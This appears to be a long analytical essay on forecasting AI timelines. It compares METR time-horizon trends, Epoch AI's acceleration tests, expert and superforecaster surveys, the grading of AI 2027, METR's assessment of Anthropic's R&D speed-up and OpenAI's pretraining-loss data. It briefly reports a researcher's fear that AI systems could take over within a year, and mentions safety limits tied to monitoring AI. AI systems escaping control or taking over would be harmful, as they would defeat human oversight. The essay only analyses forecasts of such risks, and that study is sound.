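To compare these two answers, we need an assumption about how labour and computing power combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

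software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this model, losing 30% of the compute slows progress by about 15%, which an uplift of 1.34 would offset. The same survey therefore implies an uplift of 1.67 from one question and 1.34 from the other. Both are far below 4, even though OpenAI's staff had newer models than Anthropic's did in the spring. Answers about a hypothetical trade are still only opinions, but the result suggests that the way a company asks about uplift affects the answers about as much as what its agents can do.

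In the model, an uplift of 4 with the same amount of compute for experiments would make AI progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast, rather than four times. In practice, companies also add compute. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

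### Usage and accepted work

Measures of usage grow much faster than measures of success. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, an average of one doubling about every five weeks. In October, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. OpenAI notes that such an increase can come from more activity, a switch to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave. A forecaster who extrapolated usage as if it measured ability would expect nearly any milestone very soon.

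Some internal records come closer to measuring results. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours because attendance declined. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over these questions. This suggests that agents are solving a real problem for staff, though the records don't include a success rate and cover only one kind of work.

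Outside the AI companies, researchers have asked people to judge whether they would accept an AI's work. METR had maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and they would have rejected about half of it. The models in that study dated from 2024 and 2025. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges decide whether a client would accept an AI's work on 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video production. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, but that result is much too old to show what current models can do. More recently, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, which also suggests that passing a test is easier than producing work that people will use. The size of the difference varies with the job.

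### Level, growth or both

A record of real work is useful for checking a benchmark's level if the work resembles the target, the record covers the success rate in question, and the forecaster measures human time the same way in both. A constant gap between the two then delays every threshold by the same amount, which is about 17 months for an 18-fold gap at four months per doubling. If differences in how people count human time explain a factor of five, the remaining 3.6-fold gap gives a delay of about seven months.

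Lowering the current time horizon because agents do worse outside the test is appropriate only if the threshold refers to hours of real work. Some forecasters set a very high threshold, such as a one-year horizon on METR's tasks, partly because they already expect this gap. Lowering the current horizon as well would count the gap twice.

Checking growth is harder, because the method and the mix of tasks also have to stay the same between the two dates. If they do, an error in the units hardly affects the growth estimate, for the same reason that errors in METR's human times hardly affect its doubling time. OpenAI applied one method to March and October but couldn't keep the tasks the same. Its record is therefore a reasonable check on level, within a wide range, but only a weak check on growth. The five-month doubling time at 50% success gives a forecaster no strong reason to reject METR's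 trend, and the 19-month figure at 80% is too fragile to replace it.

A record of real work can serve as a check on benchmark trends only when the company also controls the tasks. For instance, it could save a random sample of delegated tasks, including the files and instructions the agent received, and rerun the sample with each new model. The difference in success rates would then show how much the agents had improved at that work, even if people had since changed what they delegate.

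## Using surveys and forecasters' judgement

Someone has to judge how much ability the target needs and how long the present trend will last, because even a perfect record of the work that AI agents complete would not settle either question. A forecaster can collect such judgements from thousands of researchers, a panel or a few well-known individuals, and the answers range from 2027 to the next century.

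### Who forecasts what

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still called this the most recent large survey of experts, and AI Impacts seems not to have published a newer one. The results look more recent than they are because a journal published them in October 2025. Respondents answered before the first reasoning models came out, and a median that moved 13 years in one year may have moved a long way since.

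The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. In April and May 2026, the panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median forecast of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

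Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts their overall median at about 2057. Comparing 2050 with an unconditional forecast makes the experts' median look about seven years earlier than it is.

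In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and update forecasts, was November 2030. The forecasters gave a 50% probability to a date between March 2028 and October 2036. The criteria, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, include passing as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who try to identify the machine, assembling a complicated model car and scoring at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions. A related question with a weaker target, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), had a median of September 2027.

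Some well-known individuals expect even faster progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions to METR's November report on Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk that AI systems take over within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and his co-authors think it is likely.

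| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines could carry out every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
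| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI system | November 2030 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI system | September 2027 |

Differences in definition don't offer a simple explanation for the gap between the panel and Metaculus. The panel's definition of AGI doesn't require a robot, which should make the forecast date earlier. However, it requires AI to beat strong professionals in every office occupation, which Metaculus doesn't.

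Survey results also depend on who responds. In the website AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025, half of the 421 forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The definition Epoch AI quotes for this survey matches the one in the AI Impacts survey, which gave 2047, so most of the 17-year difference probably comes from who answered and when. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and X, and three quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

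### How wording changes the date

The two medians from AI Impacts cannot both be right. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore be at least as likely by any given year as high-level machine intelligence. Instead, the respondents put the 50% date for full automation 69 years later. The gap is smaller for the 10% dates, which were 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation.

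Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as nursing, that they find hard to imagine without a human, while "task" makes them think of something small and technical. Whatever the reason, the answers depend heavily on details that should make no difference. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

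Respondents can also read one definition in different ways. Epoch AI thinks the definition in the AI Digest survey seems to include robotics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises the same target as AI better than humans at every cognitive task, which would leave out physical work. The 421 forecasters may therefore not all have been predicting the date of the same event.

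Averaging 2047 and 2116 would not fix this, because the result would not be a forecast of either event. It makes more sense to use the answer to the question closest to the event of interest, and to treat the gap between the two dates as a rough measure of how firmly respondents hold their long-range forecasts. If the wording stays the same, changes between survey waves are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. The median date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so the wording affected the size of the change but not its direction.

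### Track records over one year

The AI Digest survey is the best available test of one-year forecasts. The table compares its median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The starting values include available scores for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in December 2024.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
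| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters, an unusually bullish group, were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated by $14.4 billion. Part of that error came from the starting value, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting value of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so a better starting value would have removed at most $3.2 billion of the error. The forecasters also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to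 name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

In January, Cotra, who came third in that survey, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was one doubling short of that with more than ten months of the year left, so in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

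That correction may have gone too far. METR's November update put the horizon at about 40 hours, which is 0.7 doublings above her January median and 1.3 doublings below 100 hours. It also matches her original 80% quantile. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then, but as of December her January forecast looks less inaccurate than it did in March.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake. When the spring survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a little over eight months later. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the average pace since 2019 but is slower than the recent pace. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

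The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. At one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would pass eight hours around September 2027, but the experts' median date was 2030. Either they expected a marked slowdown, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer to the trend. In an earlier wave, AI soon outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations on benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert had forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on a test of difficult programming problems.

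### Longer forecasts and the grading of AI 2027

Multi-year forecasts of AI progress have been both too late and too early. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Decoder reported in 2023 that Metaculus forecasters expected a weakly general AI system in January 2026, but the Metaculus question was still open in the second half of that year.

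Long-range median forecasts also swing widely before anyone can check them. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 by October, and back in 2030 about a year later. Small groups' forecasts swing too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, and within a year the group's forecasters had reversed most of that shift.

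Collective forecasts have a good record on shorter-term questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened (events given a 70% chance occurred roughly 70% of the time), but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on questions that may stay open for decades.

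*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is easier to check than most long forecasts because it includes figures for many intermediate dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared those figures with events and expressed each result as a pace, where 50% means that reality is moving half as fast as the scenario. For example, the scenario had AI company valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, which is a pace of about a third. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

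Overall, they put the pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. The scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up the whole of 2027, which is roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Months after publication | Start of transition | End of transition |
|---|---|---|---|
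| 100% | 21–33 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | 28–44 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | 32–51 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and the pace they found depends on how they combine them. The February figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse indicator. For METR's 80% time horizon, the pace is 104% against the trajectory from Lifland and Kokotajlo's model and 66% against the trajectory they originally published, which contained an error.

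Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explain in a note added later to *AI 2027* (2025) that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. A pace below 100% therefore doesn't mean that they had expected faster progress than occurred. The table is also based on a constant pace, which may be wrong. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this indicator five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

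### What a year of accurate forecasts can show

The forecasters in the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks, but that is not a good reason to trust their median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of inference naive, and the survey results support that criticism. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the year's results give us no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

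Forecasts of five benchmarks in one year also amount to fewer than five independent tests because, as Epoch AI notes, scores on several of the benchmarks are correlated across models. One unexpectedly good model can therefore make a whole set of forecasts too low. More importantly, a one-year forecast of a score tests only the forecaster's view of the trend, not the threshold. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks the resolved forecasts that would show whether anyone's AGI dates are reliable.

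People can therefore expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ more over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI than over how fast scores will rise.

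A higher threshold alone could hardly explain a gap that large. At one doubling every four months, a date 20 years later allows 60 more doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about a billion billion. Nobody thinks AGI needs to complete tasks that long. Someone who accepts the recent trend and still expects a wait of several decades must think either that the trend will slow sharply or that the target depends on something the benchmarks don't measure. A forecaster can ask which they believe and look for evidence about it.

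There is also reason to expect a delay in AI's effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of the effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. Someone with this view could accept an early date for Automated Coder and still expect most offices to change slowly. Fast revenue growth is some evidence against a long delay, though companies can buy AI well before they reorganise around it.

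### Counting the same evidence twice

Experts' dates are not a fully independent check on an extrapolation of METR's chart, because the experts have seen the chart too. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, and they brought their dates forward in April 2026 partly because of its newer data.

Suppose the chart alone suggests 2029, and everything else an expert knows suggests 2037. An expert who finds both equally convincing will answer 2033. A forecaster who then averages this answer with the chart's 2029 gets 2031. The chart now has three quarters of the weight instead of half, and the forecast has moved two years earlier without any new evidence. The close agreement between 2029 and 2033 may also make the forecaster too confident.

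Asking more experts doesn't help if they all rely on the same source. After METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates forward within days. Their revisions mostly reflect one piece of evidence. Mowshowitz complains that many of them should have moved their dates months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

The AI Impacts survey avoids this particular problem because its respondents answered more than a year before METR published the chart. But the survey is independent of the chart only because it is older, which is a poor reason to prefer its 2047 date.

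A better approach is to find out why experts changed their minds. Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder moved about 18 months earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A little over six of those months came from a lower threshold he adopted at the same time. Most of the rest came from METR's new data and a faster estimate of the trend. A forecaster using the chart already has both, so only the change in threshold would be new information.

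### Asking for thresholds and conditional forecasts

Experts can also supply the threshold directly, leaving the forecaster to work out the date from the trend. For instance, one could ask what 80% time horizon Automated Coder would require. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose three experts give thresholds for the 50% horizon, which now stands at 40 hours and doubles every four months:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait |
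|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 3.6 | 15 months |
| 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 23 months |
| 8,000 hours | 7.6 | 31 months |

The experts' estimates differ by a factor of 16, but the resulting dates differ by only 16 months. If the trend changes, the forecaster can recalculate the dates without asking the experts again.

Thresholds are not completely independent of the chart either. Opus 4.6, which prompted Kokotajlo to lower his threshold, was also one of the new points on METR's chart. Experts might also choose a threshold to fit a date they already favour. Asking for the threshold before mentioning dates reduces that temptation. Experts should also be able to answer that no time horizon would be enough.

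Researchers can also ask forecasters for conditional predictions. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI achieved certain test results. The respondents did not have to predict whether AI would achieve those results, so a forecaster can use the trend in test results to estimate that separately.

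Suppose the trend gives a 60% chance that some model will have a 500-hour time horizon by the end of 2027. Experts put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 at 50% if that happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

If new measurements raise the first number from 60% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 42%. The chart affects only the first number, and the experts' judgement affects only the 50% and the 10%, as long as the experts actually imagine each result instead of repeating their usual forecast.

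Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones because only one of the two conditions will come true, so the forecast for the other can't be checked. They also require many more answers, which used to make them expensive. AI may make them cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by only 0.26 points per question on Metaculus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those were ordinary questions, however, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the skills that researchers still need to test.

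## Testing how far the forecast depends on metric, data and curve

Once a forecaster has chosen a threshold, the other choices are easy to test one at a time. Suppose the 50% time horizon is 16 hours, about the longest that METR could measure reliably before its November update, and the threshold is 2,000 hours, or one working year. The threshold is 125 times the current value, or 7.0 doublings away. Reaching it would take 25 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and 49 months at the older doubling time of seven months.

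| Version of the forecast | Doublings | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| Threshold of 500 hours | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Threshold of 8,000 hours | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 9.3 | 34 months | 65 months |
| Current horizon of 40 hours | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 7.0 | 19 months | 36 months |

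The 80% row starts from 3.1 hours, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, and assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon.

The doubling time matters most, since moving from 3.6 to seven months adds two years to the base case. At the faster pace, the threshold would have to be nearly 100 times as high to cause the same delay. If the forecaster trusts only the doubling times estimated for recent models, which range from three to five months, the base case ranges from 21 to 35 months. Raising the threshold from 500 to 8,000 hours shifts the forecast by about the same 14 months. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the faster pace of recent years is real and whether it will last.

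### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed by combining four metrics, eight curves and four ways of preparing the data. Two of the metrics were the ECI, extended back to March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. Epoch AI built the other two from models' results on individual questions. One covers mathematics, from competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath, and the other covers WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

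Forecasters can prepare the data in several ways because it isn't obvious which models belong on a trend line. Epoch AI first used only models that set a new record, then only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also used the best score available on each day, and the same series with straight lines drawn between records. The straight lines prevent a company from appearing to speed up merely because it releases models more often.

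The eight curves make different assumptions about the pace of progress:

| Curve | Assumed pace |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One constant pace for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with a possible hinge | Constant, or constant before and after one change |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly |
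| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises in proportion to a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

A flexible curve usually fits past data better than a straight line, even if it predicts badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured its errors on later data, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after each cutoff. It also removed observations in turn to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on a single model or a short period.

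Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models arrived with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusion with all four ways of preparing the data. But several curves with a steadily rising pace also predicted well, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than for any particular growth rate.

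A six-month test can hardly separate those curves. Suppose an index stands at 160 and gains 14 points a year. If that pace itself rises steadily, by two points a year every year, then after six months the index will be only a quarter of a point higher than it would be at a constant pace. That difference is far smaller than the error in a typical ECI score. Yet the index will reach 200 after 29 months instead of 34.

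On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working with only five attempts and no outside tools. A computer can usually check the answers on the other three metrics, which suits reinforcement learning, so the faster pace on those metrics may not extend to work whose quality is hard to check.

But Epoch AI may have missed an acceleration on WeirdML V2, because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Suppose the pace rose from 9 to 14 points a year, and chance typically moves each model's score by two points. Five models spread over one year would determine the earlier pace only to within about five points a year, so the earlier pace could easily look as fast as the later one. Nine models spread over two years would determine it to within about two. The WeirdML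 result is therefore weak evidence against acceleration, but a good reason to look for more benchmarks outside mathematics and ordinary programming.

Epoch AI can't tell which change around the arrival of reasoning models mattered most, because the changes all happened within a few months. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users could spend more computing power on each answer.

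### Breaks in the ECI, company by company

The size of the 2024 break depends on how one divides the data. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI allowed one change in growth rate and found that the ECI's growth had increased by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons had increased by 40% in October. When Epoch AI sorted the record-setting models by type instead of date, it found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models, 2.3 times the 6 points a year for the others. The date of a break is also hard to determine, because moving it by a few months often makes little difference to the fit.

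A speed-up at one company can break the industry's trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic by separating the companies' ECI scores. On this reading, the 2024 break happened at OpenAI, which then overtook its competitors and set most of the records, while Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two.

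Epoch AI's published scores broadly support this description. OpenAI's best score rose only three points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It jumped by nearly eight points when o1-mini came out the next month, and then rose by about 14 points a year until April 2026. The table shows straight lines fitted to the Anthropic models that set a new record for the company:

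| Anthropic models | Points a year | Relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) | 13 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 (September 2025 to June 2026) | 19 | 1.4 |
| The same period without Fable 5 | 16 | 1.2 |

The scores show a speed-up in late 2025, but removing Fable 5 cuts it roughly in half. Drawing a straight line from the first model to the last, instead of fitting one to all of them, changes the speed-up factors to 1.7 with Fable 5 and 1.3 without it. Public scores up to mid-2026 therefore can't establish that Anthropic's pace doubled.

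### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

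The public part of the case rests mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, where METR's central estimate is a factor of 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists how this estimate changes under other assumptions. Other analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the factor to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

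Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the results from public models alone could fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart without trend lines, with only public models and with only the Opus family. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. The distinction matters for a forecast because a jump raises the index only once. Suppose an index gains 29 points in a year, nine of them from a jump. A forecaster who expects another 29 points in each of the next two years will be 18 points too high by the end.

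METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that share splits a doubling of the pace into a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8) from AI and about 1.15 from everything else. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

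Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

Suppose the claim is true, and that half of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. If labour and research compute matter equally, as they nearly do in Greenblatt's model, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. On similar assumptions, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much.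 She raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which matches METR's conclusion about the company, but developers have overestimated their own uplift before. The survey of OpenAI's staff implied uplifts of only 1.3 to 1.7. Either Anthropic's researchers get far more from their agents than OpenAI's do, or at least one set of answers is badly wrong, or AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

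### One cause or two

Nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. In 2024, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning helped OpenAI progress faster, when coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. The same method may have produced a similar gain at Anthropic about a year later. If so, it is odd to attribute OpenAI's speed-up to a training method but Anthropic's to AI doing research.

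The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method can raise the pace of progress once, after which it stays at the new level. If AI is causing the speedup, better models should make the next models arrive even sooner, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That assessment persuaded Lifland and colleagues to move their forecast dates earlier.

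METR's finding on compute counts against the simplest version of nostalgebraist's argument, that Anthropic merely trained with more computing power. But a company can move compute to reinforcement learning from pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, without increasing the total. Monthly compute figures for each stage would show whether the acceleration coincided with such a shift. METR saw data of this kind and still favoured AI as the main cause, which is a reason to take its view seriously.

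Scores from other companies would also help, because if agents are the cause, companies whose researchers rely on similar agents should speed up at about the same time. OpenAI's scores rose by a steady 14 points a year up to April 2026, and Google reported no significant acceleration in its research as a whole. Both fit nostalgebraist's reading better. However, OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of agents after April, so its scores from late 2026 and 2027 will be a fairer test.

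The most direct test would be for Anthropic to randomly assign some research projects its newest agents and others agents from a year earlier, give both groups the same compute, and compare how much each improved the models. This would be expensive, and researchers might resist it. A cheaper check is to see whether the pace keeps rising over the next several models, though by then the forecast will be less useful.

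The timing is uncertain as well as the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Prediction loss as a yardstick

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so a measure of pretraining alone could help separate these explanations. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is always 25%, the loss is ln(4), or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity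 mean better prediction.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. As a first step, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own code that it had kept out of training.

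Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted the loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% per year before and about 14% per year after.

The factor of seven is sensitive to small changes in the earlier slope because that slope is close to zero. If loss had really fallen by 0.044 a year before 2026, the later pace would be only 3.5 times as fast, even with the same later data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the factor ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend. All of these figures imply a large acceleration, but the factor is too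 uncertain for a forecaster to use seven as a multiplier.

The way OpenAI measured loss may also have flattened the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for GPT-4o's change in how text is divided into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. The loss per token is 0.8 if the passage is divided into 250 tokens and 1.0 if it is divided into 200. A switch to fewer, longer tokens would therefore hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain the fall in 2026 if the later models all use the same tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result.

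Even if the measurements are right, the jump may reflect delayed progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from about March 2026 in similar terms. The company could also use computing power accumulated in the meantime. Gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the leading explanation.

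If gw is right, we should average the stall and the recovery together. Two years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year give a total fall of 0.16 over 2.75 years, or about 0.06 a year. That is less than half the pace on the steep part of the curve. Loss should then fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep it falling at about 0.156 a year or faster. We should be able to tell which is happening from the next few base models.

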